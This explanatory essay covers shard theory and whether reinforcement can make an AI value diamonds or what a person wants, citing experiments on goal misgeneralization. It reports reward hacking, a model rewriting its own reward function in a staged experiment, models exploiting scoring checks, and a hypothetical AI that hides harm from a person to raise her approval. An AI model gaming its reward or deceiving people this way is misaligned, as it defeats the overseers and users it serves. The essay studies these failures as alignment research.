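# Training an AI to Value What People Want Rather Than Physical Objects

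## What does it mean to point reinforcement at a concept?

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope proposed shard theory in 2022 to explain how learning agents, human or artificial, come to value things. They hold that reward strengthens the computations that led to the rewarded action. Those computations use concepts the agent already has for understanding its surroundings, so the resulting values are about the things those concepts stand for. A designer who wants an AI to value something would then have to make sure the AI is using the right concept when the reward arrives.

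Turner worked this out in detail for an AI that learns to value diamonds, which are physical objects that trainers can put in front of a camera. But an AI has to infer "what this person wants" from a model of that person's mind. The concept has vague boundaries, and the AI's understanding of it will change as the AI learns more about psychology. We don't yet know whether reinforcement can attach a value to such a concept, and we need to define some terms to ask the question precisely.

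### Learning to predict, then learning to act

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts and receives a number called the reward, then training adjusts the agent slightly to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. The agent's policy is the part that turns a situation into an action, or into a probability for each possible action. In modern systems, the policy is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The reward may come from a person pressing a button, a program that checks whether code runs, or a second network that imitates human ratings.

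Developers now rarely apply reinforcement to an untrained network. They first train the network to predict large amounts of text or images, in a stage called pretraining. To predict well, the network has to build a world model, the part of it that represents how things are and what is likely to come next. A concept, as used here, is a representation in that world model that becomes active when the agent takes something to be present or true.

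In a 2023 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Pope said that in both brains and language models, most cognition comes from prediction, and a relatively small amount of reinforcement then directs it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), published on Anthropic's alignment blog, gives a somewhat different account of how AI assistants are made, in which pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters, and later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On either account, the network already has many concepts, including concepts of people, before it receives its first reward.

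### What a single reward changes

The simplest policy makes one yes/no choice. Suppose a robot decides whether to pick up whatever is in front of it. Let *x* be a feature that equals 1 when the robot's world model represents rubbish in front of it and 0 when it does not, and let *w* be the weight on that feature. The probability of picking up is *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*wx*)), which is one half when *w* is zero and rises towards 1 as *w* grows. Let *a* be 1 if the robot picks the thing up and 0 if it leaves it. The policy-gradient rule is then:

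**change in weight = learning rate × reward × (*a* − *p*) × *x***

The learning rate is a small number that sets the size of each step. The product (*a* − *p*) × *x* is the rate at which the logarithm of the chosen action's probability changes as the weight changes.

A robot starts with a weight of zero, which gives it a 50% chance of picking up rubbish, and has a learning rate of 0.1. If it picks up rubbish and receives a reward of 1, its weight rises by 0.1 × 1 × (1 − 0.5) × 1, or 0.05, and its probability of picking up rubbish next time rises to about 51.2%. A penalty of −1 would have lowered the weight by the same amount. Once the robot picks up rubbish 95% of the time, a further reward adds only 0.005 to the weight, because the action was already nearly certain.

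For shard theory, the important factor is the last one, *x*. If *x* is 0, the weight does not change, however large the reward. Credit therefore goes only to features that are active at the time, and to all of them alike. If the training room has blue walls and the robot has a feature for them, the first reward adds 0.05 to the weight for rubbish and 0.05 to the weight for blue walls, so the robot becomes slightly more inclined to pick up anything in a blue room. The two weights diverge only when one feature is active without the other. If the robot later picks up a book in the blue room, with no rubbish about, and receives a penalty, the weight for blue walls drops back almost to zero and the weight for rubbish stays the same.

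Unlike the features in this toy example, a large network's features are not fixed. Reinforcement also updates the weights that compute them, so it can change a concept or help form a new one. Turner thinks a network changes more easily in ways that build on concepts it already has. The formula is compatible with this hypothesis but does not establish it.

### Reward as reinforcer

Averaged over many trials, the rule moves the weights in the direction that raises expected reward fastest, so it is fair to say that the training process optimises reward. Many people have concluded from this that a capable agent trained this way will itself pursue reward, and will seize the reward button if it can.

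Turner argued in 2022 that this does not follow. In the formula, reward multiplies a change to the agent. If an agent's rubbish-related computations have been strengthened each time it put rubbish in a bin, it has no particular reason to want the button, even after it learns what the button does. Pressing the button would turn it into an agent that presses buttons, and less rubbish would end up in bins.

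Turner argues that selecting for agents that get a lot of reward is equally selecting for agents that pursue whatever reliably accompanies reward. If the goal in a training maze is always the only red object, training selects just as strongly for agents that go to red objects. This answers the objection that training ought to produce agents that care about reward because it selects for agents that get a lot of it. But the same reasoning also gives designers no assurance that an agent will value what they intended.

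*ML Interpretation Shard Theory* (2022) restates the point in machine-learning terms, as a difference between direct and amortised methods. A direct method works out the best action afresh for each decision, while an amortised method stores and reuses what has worked before. Policy gradients are amortised, and on this reading shards are cached behaviours.

The argument depends on the algorithm. Turner made it for policy-gradient methods in which the agent does not plan with an explicit model of reward. He accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent that by definition chooses whatever it predicts will bring the most reward, would pursue reward. According to a forum question titled *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern disagreed with Turner and argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms.

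In *2025-Era Reward Hacking Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner (2025) also withdraws part of the original case. Turner had argued in 2022 that an agent would not know about reward early in training, so there would be no thoughts about reward to strengthen. But language models are trained on a great deal of text about reward before reinforcement begins, so a feature for "this will score well" may be active from the start, and the update would strengthen it like any other active feature. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than before, but still predicts that ordinary training will not spontaneously produce an agent that prefers reward without the task to the task without reward.

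Turner's main evidence is an Anthropic experiment designed to lead a Claude model, in stages, to rewrite its own reward function. The model did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. This is reassuring about tampering in that model, but it is much less informative about agents that leave the reward mechanism alone and choose whatever they expect to score well. Turner acknowledges having no experimental data on those agents.

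### What a shard is

A shard is a learned influence on decisions, built by past reinforcement and active only in some contexts. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of a person whose reward circuitry responds to a friend's smile. The response strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to spend time with the friend or to tell a joke. After this happens enough times, the person has a lasting tendency to favour the friendship, and this tendency is strongest in situations like those in which it formed.

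An agent will have many shards, and they may favour different actions. Turner and Pope describe shards as "bidding" for plans, a metaphor for how an active shard raises the probability of plans that the world model predicts will lead to its object. They do not suppose that each shard is itself an agent.

Early shards are close to reflexes, such as grabbing rubbish when it is in view. They become more flexible by drawing on the world model. A robot that represents rubbish as lying in the next room may happen to go through the door, see it, pick it up and receive a reward. The update then also reinforces going through the door when the robot believes there is rubbish beyond it. After enough of these updates, the shard begins to influence the robot's plans even when no rubbish is in view.

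### Having a concept, acting on it, valuing its object

Turner and Pope use "value" for any contextual influence on decisions, and they accept that this is broad enough to include a pull towards doughnuts. For a target like "what this person wants", a definition this broad hides important differences.

An agent *has* the concept if its world model represents what people want, which in the formula means that the feature *x* exists. The agent may use this representation only for prediction. A language model, for example, needs some representation of what people want to continue a novel sensibly, since characters act on their wants, but it can have one without being disposed to help anybody.

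An agent *acts on* the concept if the representation affects what it does, meaning the weight on *x* is not zero. This doesn't imply that the agent cares, either. A con artist understands very well what the victim wants and uses that knowledge to cheat them.

An agent *values* what the concept refers to when it favours plans because its world model predicts that the person will get what she wants. Unlike a reflex, which is triggered by a feature of the present scene, this value depends on a feature of the predicted outcome. The agent would reject a plan that only left it believing she was satisfied, because its world model would predict that she was not. Turner uses the same reasoning to explain why most people do not want to stimulate their own reward circuitry: they foresee that the friends and projects they care about would do worse.

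Researchers can tell these conditions apart by offering choices in which they lead to different actions. For example, an agent might choose between giving a person what she wants without anyone finding out and earning her thanks by fooling her. The evidence is still imperfect because, as Turner points out, different motives can produce identical behaviour. Turner adds that a model's written reasoning does not establish its motive, since a model that writes about getting a high reward may only mean doing well.

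In the AXRP interview, Pope said that part of a person's values lies in which plans come to mind at all, before they weigh one against another. Someone thinking about how to get their mother out of a burning building thinks of calling the fire brigade. They don't think of an explosion that throws her body clear, although that would also get her out. A network that has learned to predict human writing may pick up a similar bias in the plans it generates. If so, pretraining supplies the concept of what people want and some of the inclination towards it, leaving less for reinforcement to teach.

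### The theory's standing

Turner moved from theory to experiments at the end of 2022. In October 2024, Turner judged shard theory broadly correct, but would have preferred the name "shard frame" and thought it fit chatbots less naturally than agents that act in an environment. MATS's *Team Shard*, the page for a research programme that Turner mentors with Alex Cloud of Anthropic, credits the theory with helping to produce several experimental techniques, including a way to steer a language model by adding a vector to its internal activity. It also invites applicants to put the theory on "firmer mathematical footing", which suggests that no formal version exists yet.

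Outside opinion is mixed. A forum discussion, *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, uses a list that divides the theory into nine theses. One is that shards generally concern things in the agent's world model rather than raw sensations or reward. Another is that designers can reliably shape an agent's final values by changing the reward schedule. A reader could accept the claim about world models and still doubt the one about reward schedules. One participant thinks shard theory describes present language models fairly well but calls it "dangerously incomplete" for more capable ones, which might reflect on their many influences and settle into maximising something, perhaps reward itself.

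According to a reply to Turner's 2025 essay, models such as OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, do in a weak sense want to "solve the task", but what they treat as the task is closer to what the scoring checks than to what the human intended. Such a model fits shard theory, since it has acquired a value built on a concept from its world model. But it has learned the wrong concept, which matters to the person who asked for help.

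### From diamonds to people

Turner chose diamonds to ask whether designers can give an AI a value of their choosing without first having to say what people value or what future they want. Turner conceded that replacing human values with diamonds was a real simplification, and expected training stories to be harder to tell for human values. But Turner also predicted that people would still be able to tell them, and that they would not be "fundamentally and unstoppably harder". For the human case, Turner had a fairly modest aim in mind, an AI that really helps people, among other goals, rather than one that perfectly maximises human values.

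Turner did not support this prediction with a worked example involving people. It seems to depend on an AI's concepts of people being similar enough to its concept of a diamond for the same kind of update to work on them. For "what this person wants", the AI would need a feature that tracks her wants and is active when the reward arrives. Training would also have to include cases in which getting what she wants does not coincide with the smiles and thanks that usually accompany it, and someone would have to be able to identify those cases.

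## How is reinforcement supposed to attach to diamonds?

*A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, an essay Turner published in October 2022, tells the story of an AI that learns to value diamonds through ordinary training methods and still values them after becoming far more capable. The AI only has to end up making a lot of diamonds, not as many as possible. In the story it kills everyone, which Turner allows because making diamonds is the only goal of the training. He made up many of the details and expected a good number of them to be wrong. He thought general AI was more likely to come from language models than from the robot in his story, but he found reinforcement learning easier to think about.

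### Before the first reward

A large network first learns to predict images, text and other data. The designers include more material about diamonds than usual, so that the network has a concept of a diamond before they start rewarding it. Turner relies on the natural abstractions hypothesis, the idea that the structure of the world tends to lead different learners to group things in the same ways. If this is true of diamonds, the network's concept will be close to ours.

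The designers then add a memory and outputs that move a robot body, and train the network to imitate recordings of people, first in simulation and then in the real world. In some recordings, a person walks up to a diamond because they want it. These recordings make the network more likely to have a diamond concept, since the concept helps it predict where the person will go. They also make it possible to reward the robot for approaching diamonds, because a policy gradient can only raise the probability of an action that the agent sometimes takes, and a robot that has copied people will sometimes walk up to a diamond.

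### Diamonds, sapphires and chairs

Next, the trainers put the robot near a diamond and reward it for approaching. They never reset it between tasks, so its memory carries over, and it keeps learning to predict throughout.

Suppose the robot approaches a diamond half the time, its learning rate is 1, and the diamond activates two features, "diamond" and "shiny", both with a weight of zero. When the robot approaches, it receives a reward of 1, and the update rule for the rubbish-collecting robot raises each weight by 1 × 1 × (1 − 0.5) × 1, or 0.5. When it stays where it is, it receives no reward and the weights don't change. On average, one diamond adds 0.25 to each weight, so nothing in the training so far favours one feature over the other.

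Now the trainers replace the diamond with a sapphire and penalise the robot for approaching. The sapphire activates "shiny" but not "diamond", so the penalty lowers the "shiny" weight by an average of 0.25 and leaves the "diamond" weight unchanged. (Turner's trainers update the network on a batch of trials at once, so both changes start from the same weights.) This returns "shiny" to zero, so only "diamond" still has a nonzero weight.

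The sapphire belongs to a contrast set, a group of training cases chosen so that only the intended concept separates the rewarded cases from the penalised ones. Turner's set also has five chairs, a white shiny object, a small object and an empty scene, and he imagines between 50 and 1,000 trials in all. The table adds a third feature, "object", which is active whenever anything is in front of the robot. It gives the average change in each weight from one showing of each scene, assuming the small object is dull.

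| Scene | Reward for approaching | "diamond" | "shiny" | "object" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | +1 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Sapphire | −1 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| White shiny object | −1 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Five chairs | −1 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Small object | −1 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **+0.25** | **−0.25** | **−0.75** |

Only the weight on "diamond" rises, but the robot has also learned to avoid objects, and a diamond is an object. The three weights add up to −0.75, so it now approaches diamonds only 32% of the time. Trainers could avoid this by showing more diamonds. If they show four diamond scenes for every one of each other kind, the weights are 1 for "diamond", 0.5 for "shiny" and 0 for "object", and the robot approaches diamonds 82% of the time and sapphires 62%. Further batches would then make it approach sapphires less often. Penalised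 scenes never lower the weight on "diamond", so with enough repetition that weight comes to dominate, but the mix of scenes affects how quickly this happens.

A contrast set can only remove the correlates that its designers thought to include. If every diamond in training lies on a velvet cushion and nothing else does, "velvet cushion" gains as much weight as "diamond". Turner suggests that researchers look inside the network to see which features a diamond activates, then change the scenes until only the diamond feature distinguishes approach from avoidance.

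He also considers Charles Foster's suggestion to put a label reading "diamond" under the stone to activate the network's diamond concept more strongly. This might help because, in the formula, the update is proportional to the feature's activity. If the label doubles the diamond feature's activity, its average gain from one diamond rises from 0.25 to 0.5, while "shiny" still gains 0.25. The label is also a correlate, so some of the sapphires would need the same label.

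Turner wants all of this to happen early, while the robot's choices are still close to reflexes. The robot doesn't know then that it is being trained, so it can't approach diamonds just to collect the reward and protect some other value from change. The trainers are therefore reinforcing its real tendency to approach one kind of object and not another.

### What a few mistakes would do

Trainers will sometimes press the wrong button. Turner thinks the resulting value weakens smoothly as mistakes increase, except perhaps when it is so weak that it never becomes part of the agent's planning.

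The example supports this for random mistakes. If the trainers mix up reward and penalty in 5% of trials, a diamond adds an average of 0.225 to each weight instead of 0.25, and a sapphire subtracts an average of 0.225 from "shiny" instead of 0.25. "Shiny" still ends at zero, and "diamond" is 10% weaker than it would have been without the mistakes. Turner also considers slightly uneven mistakes, where trainers reward 99% of approaches to cut gems and 90% of approaches to uncut ones. He expects that, at worst, the agent would approach cut gems somewhat more readily.

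In Turner's case, the only mistakes are failures to give the agent rewards it should have received. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, worries more about rewarding the agent for the wrong thing, such as a convincing fake diamond, because systematic mistakes can strengthen a different value.

### Why the agent needs no definition

Older discussions of this problem often got stuck on what counts as a diamond, including how pure it has to be and which arrangements of atoms qualify. Turner thinks his trainers can ignore these questions because the robot acts on a concept, and a concept can be more or less active.

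Suppose training has brought the weight on "diamond" to 3, and a typical diamond activates the feature at a level of 1. The robot then approaches it about 95% of the time. A more doubtful case, such as a pinch of industrial diamond dust, might activate the feature at 0.5, and the robot would approach it about 82% of the time. It would approach a piece of glass that activates the feature at 0.1 only 57% of the time, little better than chance. The robot approaches the clearest cases most reliably, even though nobody has told it exactly what counts as a diamond. Turner expects a smarter version of the same agent to steer towards futures that contain typical diamonds, for the same reason. He adds that some people come to value diamonds without a precise definition or a precise system of reward.

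The typical cases will depend on who gives the rewards. In the comments on the essay, Pope predicted that the agent would develop many overlapping shards, each for a slightly different interpretation of "diamond". He expected it to prefer cut and shiny stones to unpolished ones or giant slabs of pure diamond, because the people rewarding it would mostly think of diamonds as jewellery. This preference would not matter much for an agent that only has to make plenty of diamonds.

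A graded concept raises another worry, that the agent might look for something that activates its diamond feature more strongly than any diamond could. Turner thinks this could happen a little by accident, but he doesn't expect the agent to search for such things deliberately, because it would predict that the search wouldn't lead to diamonds.

### From walking to chess

A robot that can only walk up to diamonds in plain view is not very capable, so the trainers give it harder tasks, such as winning simulated games of chess and finding its way through real mazes. At the end of each task, the robot is near a diamond and receives a reward.

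When the robot reaches a diamond it expected at the end of a maze, the reward strengthens the diamond shard's influence on its planning, as with the rubbish in the next room. The robot also develops shards for solving mazes and winning games. But diamonds appear in every task and mazes in only some, so Turner expects the diamond shard to gain the most influence. He also expects it to keep later rivals weak, because once the robot does what earns the reward, the factor (*a* − *p*) is close to zero and any new feature receives little credit.

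To make the robot want more diamonds rather than just some, the trainers offer it gambles. They penalize it for taking two diamonds for certain and reward it for taking a 50% chance of five. The gamble yields 2.5 diamonds on average, so the robot learns to choose the larger expected number, at least in gambles like these. Turner admits that it may also come to care somewhat about reward.

By the end of this stage, the robot values several things, including games, power and, more weakly, reward and human approval. Turner doesn't mind this, as long as the diamond shard is strong and active in most situations.

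Choosing the tasks may be harder than it looks in the story. In *Shard theory alignment requires magic*, Charlie Steiner argued that nobody yet knows how to choose them. He uses "magic" for a step that people must remind themselves they can't yet carry out. If the tasks get harder too quickly, training may fail, or the agent may settle for something merely better than nothing. Steiner's example is a beginner who plays chess only against Stockfish, a very strong program, and gets a reward for each piece captured. The beginner will learn to trade pieces but keep losing. Turner replied that he had already listed most of these questions as open, and that values might form so readily that the obvious choices work. Steiner asked how anyone would find that out in advance. They agree that experiments in moderately complex games could help.

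One commenter on Turner's essay doubted that an early shard would crowd out other shards in a very large network. Each update is small and strengthens every input that would have helped, so many candidate values might grow at the same time, and Turner has no experiment to settle this.

### Soares's objections

Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replied to the essay within days. He thought the training would produce an unintelligent robot that steers towards diamonds. To make it intelligent, the designers would have to put it in situations where it needs to think, and then the rewards would promote other goals, such as understanding the world or making good use of its memory.

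Turner answered that his curriculum does require thought. He said any task will do if it has a clear end, leaves plenty of room for improvement, and finishes with a diamond. He also pointed out that human experts are often good at noticing which factors matter but bad at weighing them, so even very simple statistical formulas can beat them. Reinforcement might similarly let the robot outperform the people it imitated, by finding better combinations of the skills it copied from them. He conceded that this would take a great deal of experience, and he agreed with Soares that the robot would acquire goals unrelated to diamonds. They disagree about how much those goals matter, which depends on whether, as Soares also claims, small stray values can take over once the agent reflects on itself.

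Soares's other objection to this stage was that, unless the designers are very careful, the agent will pick up many smaller goals about correlates of diamonds, such as glittering things, stones cut in a certain style, or its own closeness to diamonds rather than their existence. Turner asked why these goals should replace the diamond value instead of existing alongside it. He agreed that a badly formed diamond shard was one of the main ways the story could go wrong, but thought fairly simple measures such as the contrast set would probably be enough to prevent it.

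The diamond value has to outweigh the others when they conflict, not just exist alongside them. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes robots in which the intended influence is outweighed. These robots resemble Turner's at the end of the imitation stage. Their networks start from a pretrained model of images and text and then learn from demonstrations. When the researchers swapped the requested object with another, five of the six models almost always reached for the requested object's position in training. The sixth and best model, π0.5, usually did too, although its internal attention to the object's name had moved to the object's new position.

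Zhang and colleagues then blocked, one at a time, two routes by which an instruction influences π0.5's movements. By a strict count, the unmodified robot reached the moved object in 29 of 200 trials. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, so the robot had made some use of the object's actual position. Blocking the direct route from instruction to movement raised it to 64. The direct route carried a memory of the object's old position and usually overrode the route through the image.

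When the object was in its usual place, the robot still reached it in 199 of 200 trials without the direct route. Nobody watching the robot in familiar scenes could have told which influence controlled its behavior. These robots were never trained on anything like Turner's contrast set, which might well have corrected them. But they show that imitation can leave a strong correlate in place before the first reward, so Turner's trainers would need to move the diamonds as well as swap them for sapphires.

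Soares's point about closeness has a basis in Turner's set-up, which, as Wentworth noticed, never rewards the robot for causing diamonds to exist. A robot rewarded for approaching diamonds might only want to be near them, and might even dislike diamonds that are far away. Wentworth proposed rewarding it for the total amount of diamond in its surroundings. Turner was willing to add this, but he expected a robot that likes acquiring diamonds to start making them anyway, just as people can become enthusiastic about projects nobody has ever rewarded them for.

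Soares also thought Turner had changed the problem. MIRI had posed it as a challenge to build an AI that definitely pursues one simple thing, in the hope of learning how to aim a mind at any target. Turner said he hadn't claimed to solve that problem and considered it a bad one to work on. He compared his proposal to advising someone to use deep learning for computer vision, which is good advice even if the adviser can't explain how the finished network will work.

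### What the story needs from its target

Turner's training depends on the network forming a concept of diamonds before the rewards begin and still being able to use it while learning to act. Evidence from current robots is mixed. Xu (2026), in *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle*, tested whether a simple classifier could read an object's properties from the internal activity of seven robot models. From the part that represents the object's name, the classifier identified the general category, such as food or tool, with accuracy 41 percentage points above chance. But robot training had made 11 of 12 properties harder to read there than in the models the robot models were built from, with fragility and mass among the worst affected. Zhang and colleagues found a similar loss in two close relatives of π0.5, whose attention no longer followed a moved object after robot training.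 A concept can therefore form early and fade before anyone reinforces it, although some training methods preserve it, as in π0.5.

The trainers also need correct labels, which are easy to get for diamonds. They put the objects in the room themselves, and a jeweller can test any stone they are unsure of. But a correct label only guarantees that the right action earned the reward. A robot that approaches a diamond because it glitters also earns a correctly labelled reward, and the update strengthens whatever was active when it chose to approach. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), by Turner and two coauthors, demonstrated this problem in a language model. The model was trained on answers whose outcomes were all labelled correctly, and it still became more inclined to exploit the scoring. The reasoning included with the answers may explain this, since half of it mentioned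 a test case and 32% stated an intention to pass the tests.

This is why the contrast cases matter so much. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents without them, on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the right. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced this problem. The contrast cases don't have to cover every possibility. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, varied the coin's position only within the last fifth of the level, and their agent then went for coins anywhere.

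The number of contrasts needed varies with the task. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in a maze. When the cheese usually lay in one corner, the mouse reliably went for the cheese only once about 10% of the training mazes had it elsewhere. When the cheese usually lay on a dish, it was enough to place it off the dish in 1% of the mazes.

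They also proved that training can fail when contrasts are rare. If scores run from 0 to 1, and the correlate and the intended goal call for different actions in only 1% of levels, an agent that always follows the correlate loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that can stop anywhere within 0.01 of the best possible score can therefore end with that agent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues had more success when a second program searched for the levels on which the mouse fell furthest short of the best achievable score. In the corner maze too, 1% was then enough.

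All of these game-playing agents learned from scratch. Turner's robot would already have a diamond concept, so it might need fewer contrasts than they did. But its designers might not recognise the features it uses. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, apparently because it responded to colour more than shape.

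Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents on a simpler version of this maze. Screens make yellow by combining red and green, and many of the agents had learned to detect the yellow line through only one of those channels. Which channel an agent used was arbitrary and could change with the random seed used in training. When offered a green line and a yellow gem, many agents chose the green line, probably because they relied on the green channel rather than because they preferred the shape. A designer who built contrasts around "colour" and "shape" could miss this reliance on a single channel.

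With diamonds, trainers can at least respond to such a surprise by buying another stone or changing the lights. They will also know what reward to give in the new case, whereas Abdel Sadek and colleagues had to assume that knowledge for theirs.

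## How does "what this person wants" differ from "diamond" as a target?

Turner's trainers can check which stone is the diamond, but it is less clear what they would check to identify what a person wants. Her wants are about the world as she understands it, and she may misunderstand it or never find out whether she got what she wanted. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), John Wentworth called this the main conceptual barrier to getting AI systems to do what people intend.

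### A utility function with hidden inputs

To keep the problem simple, Wentworth replaces the person with an ideal reasoner. Her world model consists of variables, written together as *X*, which stand for the things she thinks exist and how they affect one another. She observes a few of them directly, such as the light reaching her eyes. She has to infer the rest, including trees, cars and other people's moods, and statisticians call these latent variables. Her utility function, *u*(*X*), gives a number to every way the world could be, with higher numbers for the ones she likes better. She doesn't know the true values of most of the variables, so she takes the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

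**E[*u*(*X*) | do(*A* = *a*)]**

Here E is an average over all possibilities, weighted by their probability under her model, and do(*A* = *a*) means that she performs the action herself.

So *u*(*X*) is how good things are by her standards, and E[*u*(*X*)] is how good she thinks they are. She cares about *u*(*X*). For example, she wants her friends to be happy, and merely believing that they are would not satisfy her.

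In one of Wentworth's examples, an AI shows a person pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them. Suppose she gives a world with a genocide a utility of −100 and a world without one a utility of 0. If the pictures include news reports of mass graves, she is 99% sure that a genocide took place, and her estimate is −99. If the pictures look ordinary, she thinks the chance is 1%, and her estimate is −1. The AI can raise her estimate from −99 to −1 either by preventing the genocide or by keeping it out of the news. Only prevention raises the actual utility, but she ranks the two outcomes equally, so the AI may conclude that she prefers an unreported genocide to a reported one.

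The problem gets worse when *u* depends on something that doesn't exist. A person may want ghosts to be happy. If there are no ghosts, an AI can't make them happy, and convincing her that they are happy wouldn't give her what she wants. Wentworth's pointers problem is to say which things, if any, in the world or in another agent's model correspond to the latent variables in her model. He chose the name because, to the person, these variables feel like pointers to real things.

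An AI that wants to help her will repeat her mistakes if it plans with her model, but if it plans with its own, better model, her utility function may have no inputs. She also can't simply rank the AI's proposed actions, because some of them may have no place in her model. For example, a medieval farmer could not have ranked a plan that involved genetic engineering.

Her behaviour alone can't show whether she cares about facts she doesn't observe. Suppose her utility is a sum with one term for each living person's happiness, and today's choice affects only her neighbour. She can decide by comparing the neighbour's term under each option, since the other terms cancel out. Her choice doesn't show how much she values people she will never meet, though she may value them a great deal. Wentworth also showed that averaging the latent variables out of *u* gives a new utility function that depends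 only on her observations and actions. An agent with this function would behave exactly as she does. We therefore need other evidence that she cares about the hidden facts, such as prior knowledge of what people are like.

Abram Demski, from whose essays Wentworth took the word "pointers", noted that several problems are mixed together here. One is that nobody can inspect a whole world, so even an AI with a perfect copy of her judgment would approve worlds that look good only in the parts she sees. Another is that her concepts may be convenient summaries. Demski's example is depression. Many psychologists think it is only a set of symptoms, such as low mood and poor sleep, that reinforce one another, though people talk about it as a single hidden condition that causes them. Suppose an AI models each symptom in detail and has no variable for depression. Someone who asks it to cure her depression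 doesn't want it to just convince her that she is cured, or to use her cruder model instead of its own.

Demski suggests looking at this from the person's point of view. She might trust an excellent psychiatrist's judgment of how depressed she is over her own, even if the psychiatrist thinks about depression quite differently. Similarly, the AI could use whatever model she would trust to track the things she cares about. The AI would then also have to learn what she counts as good evidence.

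These points leave open how to make an AI care about what a person wants. One commenter on Wentworth's essay imagined an alien who comes to understand human happiness perfectly but remains indifferent to it, and proposed treating motivation as a separate problem. Another reader doubted that training has to specify its target exactly, since the human reward system doesn't seem to specify people's values that way. Wentworth answered that designers still need to know which values they are aiming for, and that the result has to match those values in every respect that matters. Turner's diamond-maker can get by with an approximate match, but whether a helper can depends on how much its errors harm the person.

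### Diamonds are latent variables too

An agent has to infer the presence of a diamond, too. It concludes from camera images that there is a stone and that the stone is a diamond, not glass. The diamond puzzle that preceded Turner's shows that this inference can cause much the same trouble as inferring what a person wants.

The puzzle in Arbital's *Diamond maximizer*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, is to describe a program that would make as much diamond as possible, given unlimited computing power. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, chose diamonds because they seem to have an exact definition. The entry measures the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, where a carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons. This definition is meant to remove the complexity of human values, so that any remaining difficulty must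 come from somewhere else.

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes an agent whose designers know about atoms but not about nuclei. Every world it can imagine consists of indivisible atoms, each with a type, and carbon is type 6. Its utility function counts the type-6 atoms bonded to four others. The agent then sees the results of quantum physics experiments, which no simple world of indivisible atoms would produce. Its best explanation is that an enormous computer, itself built of indivisible atoms, is simulating everything it sees. It therefore tries to make diamonds in the world outside the simulation and ignores the carbon around it.

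A sensible agent would decide that carbon had always been six-proton nuclei. Yudkowsky calls this utility rebinding, and he knew of no formula for it. He expected the problem to arise long before an AI discovered any new physics, because an AI may find a more efficient way to represent diamonds at any time.

A commenter on the entry objected that the difficulty comes from writing the definition by hand, and that whatever process first taught the AI what a diamond is could teach it again after the physics changes. This seems right, and it favours Turner's robot, which learns its concept. But it doesn't guarantee that the robot's value will move to the revised concept, because that also depends on how values change.

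Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, gave a partial answer to the pointers problem that covers both diamonds and wants. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Each agent's variable must account for everything the observations have in common, so that once an agent knows its value, *X*₁ provides no further information about *X*₂. Alice wants a guarantee that her variable can be worked out from Bob's, whichever variable he uses. Wentworth and Lorell proved that she has this guarantee exactly when each observation alone determines her variable. Each observation must be enough because Bob might use *X*₁ itself as his variable, or *X*₂, and hers has to be recoverable from either. For example, two distant parts of a gas at equilibrium each reveal its temperature,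 and once the temperature is known, their detailed states have nothing else in common.

"Diamond" probably comes close to meeting these conditions, since two chips from one stone each reveal the material. Wants meet them less well. Suppose a person is equally likely to want tea or coffee, and any single remark or choice reveals which with 90% accuracy. Wentworth and Lorell measure the error by the uncertainty that remains after one observation. A question with two equally likely answers starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. One remark leaves 0.47 bits, while a test that identifies a stone correctly 99.9% of the time leaves 0.01. An AI that went with the majority of nine remarks would be as accurate as the test, provided that the remarks' errors were independent and the person wanted the same drink throughout. Two agents are therefore more likely to agree about a person's settled preferences than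 about passing ones.

Models can agree even when the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will. As Wentworth and Lorell note, babies learn words from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if they didn't already divide the world up much as adults do. But researchers have not tested the theory much on hard cases. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, an essay from June 2026, says that work on natural latents still lacks a good range of concrete examples.

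### Where wants differ from diamonds

Both targets, then, are things an agent infers, and both may need reinterpreting as its model improves. The table sets out how they differ.

| | Diamond | What she wants | Kind or degree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edges | Diamond dust, odd isotopes | Whims, cravings, wishes she would drop on reflection | Degree |
| Models involved | The AI's model of the stone | The AI's model of her model | Kind |
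| Variation | The same material everywhere | Differs between people and from day to day | Degree |
| Influence of the AI | Can make or destroy diamonds | Can also change what she wants | Kind |
| Source of reward | People, judging stones | Often the same person whose wants are the target | Depends on the training |

Both targets have borderline cases. An agent that had never heard of neutrons would have to decide, once it learned about them, whether carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon, counts as carbon. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. Even if we knew every relevant fact about chimpanzees' brains and abilities, we might still have to decide how much to care about them. Whenever we redefine "person" in those terms, we also make that decision, perhaps without noticing.

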